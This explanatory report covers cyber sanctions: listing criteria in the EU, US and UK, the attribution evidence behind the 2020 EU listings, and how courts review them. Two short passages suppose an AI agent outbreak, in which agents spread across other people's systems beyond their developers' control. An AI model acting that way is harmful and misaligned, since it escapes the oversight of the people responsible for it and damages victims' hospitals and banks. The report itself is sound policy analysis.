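# Cyber sanctions after attribution: how they are imposed, whether they work, and how they might apply to an AI agent outbreak

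## What cyber sanctions are and what governments want from them

Cyber sanctions are penalties that governments impose on named people and organisations they hold responsible for cyberattacks. A typical sanction freezes the target's money and property within the government's jurisdiction, bans people and companies there from paying or supplying the target, and bars sanctioned individuals from entering the country. Officials impose sanctions without a prior trial by adding the target's name to a public list, a step called a listing or, in American usage, a designation. From that day, banks, exchanges and other businesses must not deal with the target.

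### What happens to a listed party

An asset freeze stops owners from using their property but does not confiscate it. Suppose the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that imposes and enforces sanctions, lists a Russian intelligence officer who has savings in a New York bank. The bank must move the money into a separate interest-bearing account and report it within ten business days. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), the officer still owns the money but cannot withdraw it, transfer it or exercise the other usual rights of an owner. Americans say "block" where the British say "freeze", as *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (2026), by OFAC and its British counterpart OFSI, explains, but the practical effect is much the same.

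Besides freezing what the target already has, sanctions can ban others from providing more. The Council of the EU's *Sanctions against cyber-attacks* explains that nobody in the EU may make money or other economic resources available to a listed party, directly or indirectly, so a European company could not pay the officer's invoice or hand over a car. The travel ban bars the officer from entry.

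Private firms do most of the daily work, using software to screen customers and payments and blocking whatever matches the list. Sanctions can reach further than their text requires, because a cryptocurrency exchange or hosting company may drop a customer altogether to avoid the risk of a violation. RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, brought officials, researchers and security companies together in September 2025 to discuss whether cyber sanctions work. Its account includes the objection that the people on the lists often hold no assets in Western countries and rarely travel abroad. An asset freeze may therefore have no effect on them.

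### Indictments, export controls and embargoes

Governments have other ways to respond to a hack, and news reports often run them together with sanctions.

An indictment is a criminal charge that can lead to prison, but only if police arrest the accused and a prosecutor persuades a court. A sanctions listing takes effect at once and requires less proof. OFAC needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the target meets the criteria, as its acting director, John Smith, told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Conference Call by Special Assistant to the President and Cybersecurity Coordinator* (2015). The target can contest the listing only after it takes effect.

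The United States tends to use sanctions and criminal charges against the same people. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, describes two members of Silk Typhoon, the Chinese hacking group that got into the Treasury's networks through a contractor in late 2024. The Justice Department charged both, and OFAC listed one in January 2025 and the other in March. Britain usually imposes sanctions without charges, because its prosecutors need strong evidence to bring a charge and see little prospect of arresting a foreign intelligence officer.

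Export controls restrict goods and technology instead of money. The best-known example is the Entity List, a US Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that may not receive specified American technology without a licence. The list freezes no assets, so a company on it can still use its bank accounts.

Cyber sanctions are much narrower than a trade embargo, which covers a whole country. American rules forbid most trade with Cuba and North Korea, regardless of who the trading partner is or what they have done. Listing three Russian officers under cyber sanctions does not restrict any other Russian's trade, although separate sanctions over the war in Ukraine may well do so.

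### Attribution, and the wish for a penalty to follow it

Before a government can sanction anyone, it has to decide who was responsible, a step called attribution. *Cyber sanctions* (Lausberg, 2026), a policy brief comparing the EU and Britain, describes attribution as technical, legal and political work. Technical attribution traces an intrusion to particular machines and a particular group, using clues such as the attackers' code and the servers it contacts. Legal attribution settles whether a state must answer for what the group did. A state must answer for hacking by its serving intelligence officers, but international law generally holds it responsible for a patriotic volunteer's hacking only if it instructed, directed or controlled the volunteer. Political attribution is the public accusation, which a government may decide not to make even when its analysts are sure.

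On 13 July 2026, the EU publicly held the 16th Centre, a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service, responsible for espionage and sabotage. The same day, it listed nine people and four organisations for sanctions, including intelligence officers, criminals, hacktivists and companies. EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, describes the non-state part of this network as operating under Russia's "instruction, direction or control, or in support of its strategic objectives". "Instruction, direction or control" is close to the legal test for holding Russia itself responsible, but the rest of the phrase also covers sympathisers, for whose actions Russia might not be legally responsible. The EU could list both kinds because a listing requires a responsible person or organisation, but not a responsible state.

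RUSI reports that some smaller EU members value joint listings as a way to express concern and test an attribution without making a full national accusation of their own.

The experience with indictments explains much of why governments add a penalty after attribution. In May 2014 an American grand jury charged five members of the Chinese military with hacking US companies, and *Attribution by indictment* traces how such charges became a regular way for Washington to name foreign states. Few of the accused ever appeared in court. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) found that arrests "have been the exception" and that most of the charging documents served to tell the public how an operation worked, though it thought the charges might discourage some hackers from working for particular states.

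When hackers were out of reach, it was usually because of the country where they lived. Some countries had no extradition treaty with the United States, as The Daily Beast pointed out when the White House announced its first general cyber sanctions order in 2015. Others had weak computer crime laws, or a government that was itself involved. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told reporters on a call that year that sanctions would "fill in a gap" where neither diplomacy nor law enforcement could easily reach the attacker.

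Officials thought sanctions might reach an attacker's money and tools even if they could not reach the attacker. The White House's *Our Latest Tool to Combat Cyber Attacks* argued that hackers often rely on American infrastructure to carry out attacks and on American financial institutions, or their partners, to move the proceeds. Cutting off both would make attacks harder and less profitable. This argument applies better to thieves than to spies, because an intelligence officer on a state salary has no proceeds to move.

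### From the Sony hack to a general tool

Late in 2014 hackers attacked Sony Pictures Entertainment, and the US government blamed North Korea. On 2 January 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing new sanctions on people and organisations associated with the North Korean government. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Executive Order* (2015) described the order as the first part of a proportional response. Officials told ABC News that this was the first time the United States had imposed sanctions over a direct cyberattack on an American company (Dwyer, 2015, *President Obama Sanctions North Korea After Sony Cyberattack*).

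The targets were an odd choice, though. SecurityWeek's *US Slaps Sanctions on North Korea After Sony Hack* names three intelligence and arms organisations and ten officials, most of them involved in arms exports. The order let the Treasury sanction people for holding a post in the North Korean government or the ruling party, but not for hacking.

A second order, on 1 April 2015, supplied that power. It applied to serious attacks from any country, and Smith compared it with existing American sanctions on terrorism and drug trafficking, which also apply wherever the activity happens. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), the order covers attacks on critical infrastructure, large disruptions of computer networks and major thefts of money or trade secrets. It also covers companies that knowingly profit from stolen secrets, because the White House wanted to deter the people who pay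 hackers as well as the hackers. OFAC listed nobody that day. Daniel said the government would reserve the order for "the worst of the worst" and would normally try diplomacy and law enforcement first.

The EU moved more slowly. In June 2017 it adopted its cyber diplomacy toolbox, a framework for joint responses to cyberattacks, ranging from diplomatic protests to sanctions. It adopted the sanctions framework itself in May 2019. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the first listings to 30 July 2020, when the member states sanctioned six people and three organisations. That October they added two people and one organisation over the 2015 hack of the German parliament, then listed no one new until June 2024.

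The pace has picked up since. By July 2026 the EU's cyber list held 27 people and 11 organisations, and in November the EU added NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group it accuses of flooding critical infrastructure and election candidates' sites with traffic (Martin, 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*).

Britain set up its own regime after leaving the EU and has used it since 2020. Lausberg counted around 82 people and 13 organisations on the British list in March 2026, several times the EU's total. Britain and the EU first added names to their cyber sanctions lists in parallel in July 2026. Australia first used its cyber sanctions powers in January 2024, against a Russian man it linked to the 2022 theft of customer records from the health insurer Medibank.

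### Coerce, constrain, signal

Officials say they want sanctions to deter, punish, disrupt and expose. Researchers commonly group these aims into three purposes. Whether a listing looks like a success can depend on which purpose the reader has in mind.

Coercion means changing the target's behaviour. The usual cyber example is China in 2015, which involved a threat more than a sanction. The April order was in force and President Xi Jinping was about to visit Washington when China arrested a number of hackers from a list the US government had supplied. The two countries then reached an understanding on cyber espionage. The Cipher Brief called the arrests "an obvious response to U.S. threats of sanctions", but warned that it was too early to celebrate a change in China's economic spying. Several participants in RUSI's meeting thought the threat of wider economic measures had some influence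 on the 2015 talks, but saw little direct effect from listing individual Chinese hackers.

A government that cannot change a target's mind may still be able to constrain the target by making its operations harder or more expensive. North Korean hackers, for example, have to turn the cryptocurrency they steal into money they can spend, often with the help of exchanges and of mixers, services that blend many users' coins to hide where they came from. RUSI reports that sanctions and seizures together have made this conversion far more difficult and have forced the hackers to keep changing their methods. These measures have failed as coercion, because the thefts continue, but they have constrained the hackers to some extent, although the effect of the sanctions is hard to separate from that of the seizures.

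Governments also use sanctions to signal, which means stating publicly that someone broke a norm. In January 2025 the EU listed three officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, for cyberattacks on Estonia in 2020. The listing put all 27 member governments behind the accusation, since every EU listing needs their unanimous agreement, but it came more than four years after the attacks, too late to do much to interrupt the operation. RUSI concludes that the EU's cyber sanctions have served mainly as such signals. The audience includes allies, service providers and other potential attackers, and not all of them will take the message that governments intend. Russian operatives have sometimes won praise at home after a listing.

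Official statements often cite deterrence, which can be a form of either coercion or signalling. It is coercion if the aim is to make the listed group hold back next time, and signalling if the aim is to warn everyone else. One listing may serve both aims and also constrain the target, and RUSI complains that governments often announce cyber sanctions without saying what behaviour they are supposed to change. This makes it easy to judge sanctions too generously. A listing that neither changed nor hindered anything can still be called a successful signal, so that claim needs some evidence that the intended audience took notice.

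### Why the same tool might follow an AI agent outbreak

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on computers, such as running code or using accounts, with little or no human direction at each step. An AI agent outbreak happens when these agents spread or act across other people's systems in more than one country, outside the control of whoever built or ran them.

A government whose hospitals or banks were hit by an AI agent outbreak would face a largely familiar problem. The harm would have come from abroad, and the developer, the operator or the company renting out the computers might be in a country that refused to investigate or extradite anyone. Sanctions would let the government respond publicly without an arrest, and they could reach the businesses keeping the agents running as well as the people who started them.

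After an AI agent outbreak, it would be hard to decide whom to sanction. Software has no passport and cannot legally own property, so a government would have to list a person or an organisation. With state hackers, a government can assume that someone chose to attack and could choose to stop. The developer of the AI agents might want them stopped as much as the victims do, but be unable to stop them.

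## Turning an attribution into evidence for a listing

Attribution starts with evidence about machines, but a listing has to name a person or an organisation. Investigators usually connect the malware to a hacking group, then the group to an organisation such as a company or military unit, and then the organisation to the people who work in it.

The EU's first cyber listings, on 30 July 2020, are a good example because so much of the evidence has since become public. The Council listed six people and three organisations over three large attacks (WannaCry, NotPetya and Operation Cloud Hopper) and a failed attempt to get into the Wi-Fi of an international body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

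### From malware to a name

Security companies do much of the early investigation, because they see malware on their customers' computers and can compare it with samples from older attacks. In May 2017, the month of the WannaCry attack, Symantec found earlier versions of the malware that resembled the tools of Lazarus, the group behind the Sony hack. Annegret Bendiek and Matthias Schulze retrace this and several other investigations in *Attribution* (2021), a study from the German foreign policy institute SWP. They note that the WannaCry and Sony hackers used the same passwords for their zip files.

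Such similarities can mislead investigators. Hackers copy each other's code, and one group may use malware that another wrote. Some hackers also plant false clues. Investigators later concluded that Russian hackers had staged a 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde to look like the work of Islamic State.

To connect a hacking group to an organisation, investigators need records that the malware doesn't contain, such as who opened an email account or rented a server. Police can get many of these records from internet companies with a warrant. In the Lazarus case, American investigators went through about 1,000 email and social media accounts and sent 85 requests for help to other countries. User accounts, passwords and internet addresses led them to Chosun Expo, a company owned by the North Korean state.

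Intelligence agencies can sometimes identify hackers directly. According to press reports that Bendiek and Schulze cite, Dutch intelligence hacked into the network of the Russian group Cozy Bear in 2014, got access to security cameras in the building where the hackers worked, and identified some of them as intelligence operatives. Evidence like this is hard to publish because it would show the other side how it was collected and let them cut off the source.

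Even a correct name may not be enough, because banks have to work out which customer it refers to. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* (2019), which created the EU's cyber sanctions, requires each entry to give the grounds for the listing and, where available, details such as a date of birth or passport number. The first entry for Gao Qiang, a Chinese man listed over Cloud Hopper, gave his address in Tianjin down to the room number but no date of birth. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1744* (2020) added his date of birth in November 2020.

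### The evidence behind the July 2020 listings

**WannaCry** was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to release them. It began spreading on 12 May 2017 and moved between Windows computers without anyone clicking on anything, using a technique stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). SWP says it infected about 230,000 computers in 150 countries, while WorldECR's *First EU sanctions for cybercrimes target Russia, China and North Korea* (2020) puts the number at 300,000. British hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 treatments. Estimates of the damage run to £92 million in Britain and about $4 billion worldwide, but the attackers collected only about $35,000 in ransom.

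The EU listed Chosun Expo for supporting and facilitating WannaCry and several other attacks, including the Sony hack and a theft from Bangladesh's central bank. Its statement of reasons, in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020), links the company to Lazarus "including through the accounts used for the cyber-attacks". It does not identify the accounts, but American prosecutors had already done so in a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer at Chosun Expo, which they made public in September 2018. The US Treasury listed both Park and the company on the day the complaint was made public, whereas the EU listed only the company.

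**NotPetya** did more damage, around $10 billion. On 27 June 2017 hackers spread it through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, and it reached about 49,000 systems in 65 countries. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently. The shipping company Maersk and the delivery company TNT Express each put their losses at more than $300 million.

For this, the EU listed the Main Centre for Special Technologies, also known as unit 74455, which is part of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. The Council wrote that the unit plays an active role in the work of the hacking group Sandworm and "can be linked to Sandworm", but did not explain how.

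The public evidence at that point was fairly thin. The security company ESET had found similarities between the hackers' tools and malware used against Ukraine's power grid in 2016. The CIA blamed the GRU, according to *The Washington Post*, but published no evidence, and Britain named unit 74455 in February 2020. The law firm Alston & Bird's note *EU Announces First Sanctions Under EU Cyber Sanctions Regime* points out that a 2018 American indictment had also tied the unit to online accounts and other infrastructure used against anti-doping agencies. The United States did not charge six of the unit's officers over NotPetya until October 2020, almost three months after the EU listing.

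**Operation Cloud Hopper** was an espionage campaign. From 2016, the hackers broke into companies that run other firms' computer systems, including IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and used that access to reach those companies' clients. American prosecutors counted at least 25 victims in the United States and 14 elsewhere. The hackers also took the personal data of 100,000 US Navy personnel. The Council cited "significant economic loss", but Bendiek and Schulze found no public estimate of the cost, and some victims could not tell whether they had lost any data.

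The EU's listings of Gao Qiang, Zhang Shilong and their former employer, Huaying Haitai, depend heavily on one another. The Council of the EU tied Zhang to malware he had developed and tested for the hacking group APT10, and Gao to the servers that controlled the group's attacks. It wrote that the company "can be linked to APT10" and had employed both men, and it also cited that employment as a reason for listing the men. EU rules allow the Council to list someone for being associated with a responsible party. But if the evidence against the two men failed, little of the published case against the company would remain.

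Other public evidence pointed to China more than to these particular people. The malware contacted internet addresses in Tianjin, and the hackers worked during Chinese office hours. The American indictment of December 2018 charged Zhang and another man, Zhu Hua, but not Gao.

**The attempted hack of the OPCW** did no damage but left the best evidence. In April 2018 four GRU officers parked a hire car next to the OPCW building, carrying equipment that could imitate the organisation's Wi-Fi. Dutch military intelligence, reportedly acting on a British tip, had followed them since they landed at Schiphol airport. It seized their phones, laptops, cash and taxi receipts, and the phones' call logs linked them to GRU headquarters. The Dutch government presented this evidence at a press conference that October. The EU's entries for the four men include their passport numbers, two of which are consecutive.

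The Netherlands sent the four men home without charges. They had diplomatic passports, and a Dutch intelligence officer explained that "preparing for an attempt to hack is not a criminal offence". The EU nevertheless listed them all for an "attempted cyber-attack".

### Bendiek and Schulze's criticisms

Bendiek and Schulze concluded that the EU depended too much on evidence gathered by others. Much of it came from British and American intelligence, American security companies and American indictments. In PortSwigger's *Cyber sanctions can send a powerful message*, Schulze said that "every member state does its own attribution" and makes its own political and legal assessment.

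The study also argued that the EU was treating weak and strong evidence too much alike. Office hours and internet addresses are circumstantial evidence, while call logs and taxi receipts can place a particular person at the scene. Governments described their confidence in terms ranging from "a high degree of certainty" to "near certainty", but had no common scale for comparing them. The study recommended creating such a scale, clarifying the legal criteria and publishing more evidence.

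Another complaint was that technical traces rarely show why someone attacked. Experts still disagree about whether WannaCry was a clumsy attempt to make money, a way to embarrass the NSA or cover for something else. This is a problem for anyone claiming that an attack was meant to influence an election, but it matters less for a listing. The 2019 decision calls for sanctions to focus on attacks "wilfully carried out", and someone can release ransomware deliberately even if investigators never learn what the money was for.

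The EU's choice of cases was harder to defend. It imposed sanctions for spying on companies and, in October 2020, for the 2015 hack of the German parliament, from which the hackers never published anything. It imposed none over the emails stolen from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign and leaked two days before the 2017 run-off, although that looked much more like election interference. Bendiek and Schulze also objected that the EU imposed the same kind of penalty for NotPetya, which caused billions in damage, as for ordinary espionage.

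A statement of reasons is a summary, and the Council can hold more evidence in its file. Dumortier, Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020), who examined the July listings from the point of view of the people listed, acknowledge that releasing the evidence could expose sensitive security information. That partly answers the demand for more published evidence, but it doesn't explain why the EU said so little about Chosun Expo, since American prosecutors had already published the details.

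Bendiek and other colleagues later put less hope in sanctions, arguing in SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* (2024) that confrontation with the main hostile states had "largely exhausted sanctions". They still wanted better forensic work, but mainly to make attacks harder and more expensive.

### Why American listings come with more detail

In the United States, details of the attack usually come from the indictments that accompany many listings. RUSI notes that these describe the attack's timeline, the infrastructure behind it and the hackers' methods, details the EU rarely publishes. The EU has no prosecutor of its own for hacking cases, so it cannot issue an indictment alongside a listing. Britain, which seldom brings charges, has started to put more explanation into the listings themselves.

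American officials also try to go beyond the organisation and name individuals whenever they can. Former officials told RUSI that a group can dissolve or change its name, while a person keeps the same identity and contacts for years. For NotPetya, the EU named only the military unit, while American prosecutors went on to name six of its officers.

A grand jury approves an indictment after hearing only the prosecutors' evidence, and few accused state hackers ever stand trial, so the most detailed public evidence has usually never faced cross-examination. A person listed by the EU can challenge the listing in court without being arrested first, so a court may test a one-paragraph statement of reasons more rigorously than a long indictment.

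### What EU courts require

The main European precedents come from the cases of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze because the United Nations had listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The EU's Court of Justice ruled for him in 2008 and again in 2013. In the 2008 judgment, *Kadi I*, it held that EU courts must fully review whether a listing respects fundamental rights, even when the listing carries out a UN decision.

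Under *Kadi II*, the target must be able to learn the reasons for the listing and answer them. If the target disputes the reasons, the authority that imposed the listing must prove them, and the target does not have to prove innocence. The judges check whether the facts are solid enough, but one properly supported reason can justify the listing even if the others fail. The reasons must also be "individual, specific and concrete", a phrase Dumortier and colleagues take from a later case about North Korea.

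This falls well short of criminal proof. The Council can rely on a set of indirect evidence, as long as it is specific and consistent enough to connect the person to the conduct. The Council also doesn't have to warn targets before first listing them. According to EUobserver's *EU can sanction Russians without warning, court says*, the Russian telecoms company MegaFon complained that it had no chance to respond before it was listed, and the General Court, which hears these challenges first, answered that a warning would let targets move their money out of the EU.

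Secret intelligence is harder to use. Under *Kadi II*, judges may consider material that the target has not seen, but they decide whether the secrecy is justified and how much weight the material deserves. If the Council won't show it to the judges either, they must rule without it. A government with excellent evidence from a hacked camera might therefore have to choose between showing it to a court in Luxembourg and losing the listing.

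The Council sometimes loses when people challenge their listings in court. eucrim's *CJEU Rulings on Restrictive EU Measures against Russia* reports that in 2025 the General Court ruled for a relative of the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska, because a family tie alone did not prove that the relative benefited from Deripaska's business. That case involved a different legal criterion, but it suggests that judges might want more than a shared employer to connect two hackers.

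Even after someone wins in court, the Council can list them again on revised grounds. In May 2026 the court annulled a listing of the Russian businessman Mikhail Gutseriev for the second time, according to Global Sanctions' *EU Court annuls Mikhail Gutseriev’s February 2025 Belarus listing* (2026). Another Russian businessman, Dmitry Pumpyanskiy, had won in court three times by September 2025. His lawyers told Euronews (2025) that listing him again on essentially the same record would raise "serious rule-of-law concerns".

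All of these cases arose under sanctions concerning Russia or Belarus. The General Court does not appear to have ruled on a listing under the EU's cyber framework. The Council of the EU's *Notice for the attention of the natural and legal persons* (2026), published that May, tells everyone on the cyber list that they can ask the Council by 15 January 2027 to reconsider, or challenge their listing in the General Court. A serving GRU officer has little reason to go to court, since he may own nothing in Europe and a lawsuit would invite questions about his job.

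The closest test so far involved Positive Group, the holding company of a Russian cybersecurity business. The EU listed it under its Ukraine sanctions, and the EU's General Court dismissed its challenge. The judges did not have to decide who carried out a particular hack, so the ruling gives little guidance on how much forensic evidence a cyber listing needs.

Of the July 2020 listings, those over the OPCW operation would probably be the easiest to defend, since the Dutch caught the men with their equipment. The listing of the company over Cloud Hopper looks harder to defend. The Council may well have had better evidence in its file, but it would have to produce that evidence to defend the listing.

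### What American courts require

American courts give OFAC more leeway. They generally ask whether the decision was arbitrary and whether the record contains substantial evidence for it, which can be much less than the judges would need to be convinced. In a 2003 case brought by the Holy Land Foundation, a Muslim charity, a federal appeals court accepted that OFAC could rely on intelligence reports and hearsay. The law also lets the government show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the target.

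Courts do place some limits on OFAC. In 2012 another appeals court found that OFAC had violated the constitutional rights of Al Haramain, a charity in Oregon. OFAC had not given the charity adequate notice of its reasons or done enough to offset its use of secret evidence, which it could have done by, for instance, providing an unclassified summary. The charity stayed on the list because the court thought a fairer procedure would not have changed the result. A hacker in Moscow with no ties to the United States would struggle to claim even these protections.

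One American cyber listing has failed in court because of what it covered, not because the evidence about a hack was weak. The Treasury had listed Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer that North Korean hackers used to launder stolen money. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that some of the mixer's software was not property the Treasury could block, because nobody owned or controlled it. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

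### Listing hackers without accusing their government

Under recital 9 in the preamble to the EU's 2019 decision, imposing sanctions over a cyberattack "does not amount to" attributing the attack to a foreign state. Each member government remains free to decide for itself whether a state was responsible.

Poli and Sommario (2023), in *The Rationale and the Perils of Failing to Invoke State Responsibility*, asked why the clause was there. They found no similar clause in the EU's other sanctions regimes, including those on chemical weapons and human rights abuses. Their main explanation is that governments wanted to decide for themselves whether to accuse another state. Only some can investigate an attack themselves, and a government that cannot check the evidence may not want to accuse Russia just because another government does. The EU also had no common standard of evidence.

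The clause makes agreement easier, but it can produce odd results. In July 2020 the Council declared a unit of the Russian military responsible for NotPetya. Russia is legally responsible for what that unit does, yet the EU had not legally attributed the attack to Russia. Dumortier and colleagues call the distinction between sanctioning attackers and attributing their attacks to a state "rather superficial", since governments were behind most of the highest-impact attacks.

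Imposing sanctions without attributing the attack to a state makes more sense for a company like Huaying Haitai. The Council could show that the company supported the hackers without proving that Chinese officials had directed them. If it had needed to prove both, it might have had to drop the listing or disclose much more intelligence. But leaving out the state makes the accusation weaker. By SWP's count, only six of the 27 member governments issued their own public statements reaffirming the 2020 sanctions against Russia.

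Poli and Sommario worry more about a cyberattack with effects comparable to a military strike, which could entitle the victim to use force in self-defence. If governments have never agreed on how to prove which state was responsible, the victim could retaliate against the wrong one.

In EU law, cyber sanctions are meant to deter and respond to attacks, not to punish a state, and under Recital 9 the Council can impose them without any finding against one. This helps explain why the Council can act on less evidence than a criminal court would need. It also weakens the complaint that NotPetya deserved a harsher penalty than espionage. The $10 billion in damage would matter in criminal sentencing, but a government trying to prevent the next attack would care more about whether freezing a military unit's European assets would make any difference to the unit.

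Nothing in the clause stops the EU from making an accusation separately, as it did alongside its Russian listings of July 2026.

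## The legal tests and what a listing forbids

A government that knows who carried out an attack can impose sanctions only if the attack and the person or company it wants to sanction are covered by the wording of its sanctions law. That wording differs between the EU, the United States and Britain, which can affect who is listed. For example, OFAC can no longer use its main cyber order against an American hacker, while the EU has listed a company registered in Latvia, a member state.

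### The EU test

The EU put its test into two laws dated 17 May 2019, a decision and a regulation. The decision binds the member governments and contains the travel ban. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2019/796* (2019) uses the same definitions and applies the asset freeze directly to banks and other businesses.

Under the Council of the EU's decision, a cyberattack means getting into an information system, interfering with a system or its data, or intercepting data in transit, without the owner's permission or against the law. Interfering with data includes stealing data, money or intellectual property. The definition does not require malware or damage, so someone who logs in with a stolen password and only looks around has carried out a cyberattack.

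Since that covers a huge number of incidents, the decision applies only to attacks with a "significant effect". It lists seven factors for judging this:

- how badly the attack disrupted services, government or public safety
- how many people or organisations it affected
- how many member states it concerned
- how much money the victims lost
- how much the attacker gained
- how much data the attacker stole, or what kind
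- how commercially sensitive the data was

Any one of these can count, and none has a numerical threshold. The Council could therefore list people over Cloud Hopper because of the commercial data and the economic loss, even though it disrupted very little. An attempt needs only a potentially significant effect, so the Council could also list the four Russians the Dutch caught outside the OPCW.

The attack must also be an external threat. It qualifies if it comes from outside the EU, uses infrastructure outside the EU, or is carried out by someone based or operating outside the EU. It also qualifies if someone operating outside the EU supported, directed or controlled it. If a hacker in Paris attacked French hospitals through a rented server in Singapore, the attack would qualify because of the server.

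The Council may also impose sanctions over attacks on non-EU countries or international organisations when it considers this necessary for the EU's foreign policy aims. The Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026), which announced the latest cyber listing in November, cited attacks on Ukrainian and American government bodies as well as European ones.

### Facilitating an attack "by action or omission"

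The Council can list those responsible for an attack, those who support it or are otherwise involved, and anyone associated with either group. Support can be financial, technical or material. Involvement includes planning, directing or encouraging an attack, or facilitating it "whether by action or omission".

An omission is a failure to act. The decision does not specify whether the person must have had a duty to act, or must have known about the attack. The wording fairly easily covers a hosting company that does nothing after police warn it that a customer is running ransomware from its servers. A company that never received a warning is a harder case, because almost any business whose product attackers misuse could have done something to prevent the misuse. The same difficulty would arise with a developer that failed to stop its own AI agents.

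The preamble focuses on attacks "wilfully carried out", but that phrase describes the attack, not the help given to it. It therefore does not settle whether facilitating an attack requires knowledge, and a court could still read that requirement into the word "facilitating".

The Council relied on more familiar grounds when it listed Media Land, a Russian hosting company, in July 2026. In its *Décision du Conseil modifiant la décision (PESC) 2019/797* (2026), the Council of the EU accuses the company of offering services that hid customers' identities and resisted police takedowns. Selling a service designed to resist takedowns is an action, even if refusing a takedown might be an omission.

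The support criterion can cover companies that helped the attackers indirectly. In the same text, the Council listed ML.Cloud, the company registered in Latvia, because it supplied technical infrastructure to Media Land, which hosted the attackers. The Council listed Media Land's owner, Alexander Volosovik, as responsible for the attacks, involved in them and associated with Media Land. If he challenged the listing, the Council might be able to defend it by proving only the association.

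### The American test and its amendments

The American regime is still based on Executive Order 13694, which President Obama issued in April 2015, but three amendments have changed the test. The original order set three conditions for listing an attacker (Federal Register, 2015).

The activity had to come from outside the United States or be directed by people located wholly or largely abroad. It had to create, or be reasonably likely to create, a "significant threat" to American national security, foreign policy or the economy. Its "purpose or effect" also had to be one of the harms listed in the order, such as a major disruption or theft.

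"Purpose or effect" meant that either was enough. The hackers behind NotPetya may have wanted to hurt only Ukraine, but the damage to Maersk and other companies would still have counted as an effect. The order also covered attempts, so a hacker could be listed even if the attack failed and did no damage.

In December 2016, after Russia interfered in that year's presidential election, Obama expanded the order's list of harms to include stealing or altering information to interfere with elections. The amendment (Federal Register, 2017) also let the president name targets in an annex to the order.

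In January 2025, four days before leaving office, President Biden rewrote the test. Under the new wording, the activity must "have the purpose of or involve" one of the harms (Federal Register, 2025). Replacing "effect" with "involve" probably makes little practical difference, since neither word requires the attacker to have intended the harm.

Biden's other changes mattered more. He removed the word "significant" from the main threat condition and from the individual harms, so OFAC no longer has to show that a disruption or theft was significant. He also added ransomware and made gaining or attempting unauthorised access a ground for listing by itself, though the threat must still be significant in that case.

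The access provision covers espionage that the earlier provisions might not. A spy who copies government emails may disrupt nothing and make no money, and the old theft provision applied only to stealing for commercial advantage or private gain.

Biden's version also covers leaders, senior executives and board members of an organisation that took part in an attack or is already on the list. OFAC does not have to show that these people knew about the attack. The provision on material support has no explicit knowledge requirement either. But OFAC can list a company for using stolen trade secrets only if the company knew they were stolen.

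In June 2025, President Trump replaced "any person" with "any foreign person" in the two main listing provisions. Until then OFAC could list an American who took part in an attack from abroad. Jackson (2025), in *Trump Guts Biden-Era Cyber Order, Ends Sanctions for Domestic Hackers*, reported that the official reason was to prevent "misuse against domestic political opponents".

The administration also said the change made clear that the sanctions "do not apply to election-related activities". Defense One's *Trump limits use of cyber rules to punish US hackers, election meddlers* (2025) described the change in similar terms. But the amendment, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), left the election provision in place. OFAC can still list a foreigner for hacking an election authority, although the administration's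 statement suggests that it may not want to.

The June order did not define "foreign person". The 2015 order defines a "United States person" to include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone in the country. If "foreign person" means everyone else, OFAC could not list a Russian hacker with an American green card, even one living in Moscow.

### The British test

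Britain based its regime on the EU's but changed the conditions for listing. *The Cyber (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2020* require the minister to have "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the target is an "involved person". The term includes people who are or have been involved in the activity, companies they own or control, and people who act for them or are associated with them.

The original version of the regulations also requires the minister to consider whether a listing is appropriate, given its purpose and likely effects on the target. The American order and the EU decision contain no similar requirement, though EU courts can review whether a listing is proportionate.

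Britain tests for one of four harms instead of listing factors for a "significant effect". OpenSanctions' *UK sanctions relating to cyber activity* summarises the harms as undermining the integrity, prosperity or security of Britain or another country, causing economic loss, interfering with an international organisation, or affecting a significant number of people indiscriminately. Intended harm can be enough, since *The Cyber (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2020* cover activity that "undermines, or is intended to undermine" a country's security.

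The British definition does not require the attack to come from abroad. It also sets no minimum economic loss, so a modest theft from one company could qualify. The minister would still have to decide whether such a case deserved sanctions or should be left to the police.

| | EU | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main law** | Decision 2019/797 and Regulation 2019/796 | Executive Order 13694 of 2015, as amended | Cyber sanctions regulations of 2020 |
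| **Conduct** | Unauthorised access, interference or interception | Cyber activity with the purpose of causing, or involving, a harm in the order; unauthorised access | Unauthorised access or interference |
| **Seriousness** | Significant effect, judged by seven factors | Threat to security, foreign policy or the economy | One of four harms; intended harm can be enough |
| **Foreign link** | Any one of four links to somewhere outside the EU | Activity from abroad and a foreign target | None in the definition |
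| **Attempts** | Covered if the potential effect is significant | Covered | Covered |
| **Helpers** | Supporters, facilitators "by action or omission", associates | Suppliers of material support, goods or services; companies under a listed party's control; leaders | Supporters, companies under an involved person's control, associates |
| **Expiry** | Yearly unless the Council renews | None for individual listings | None for individual listings |

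The British test is the easiest to meet for an ordinary theft, and only the EU test expressly mentions omissions. The American test reaches furthest up a company's management, but it now excludes Americans.

### What banks and companies have to do

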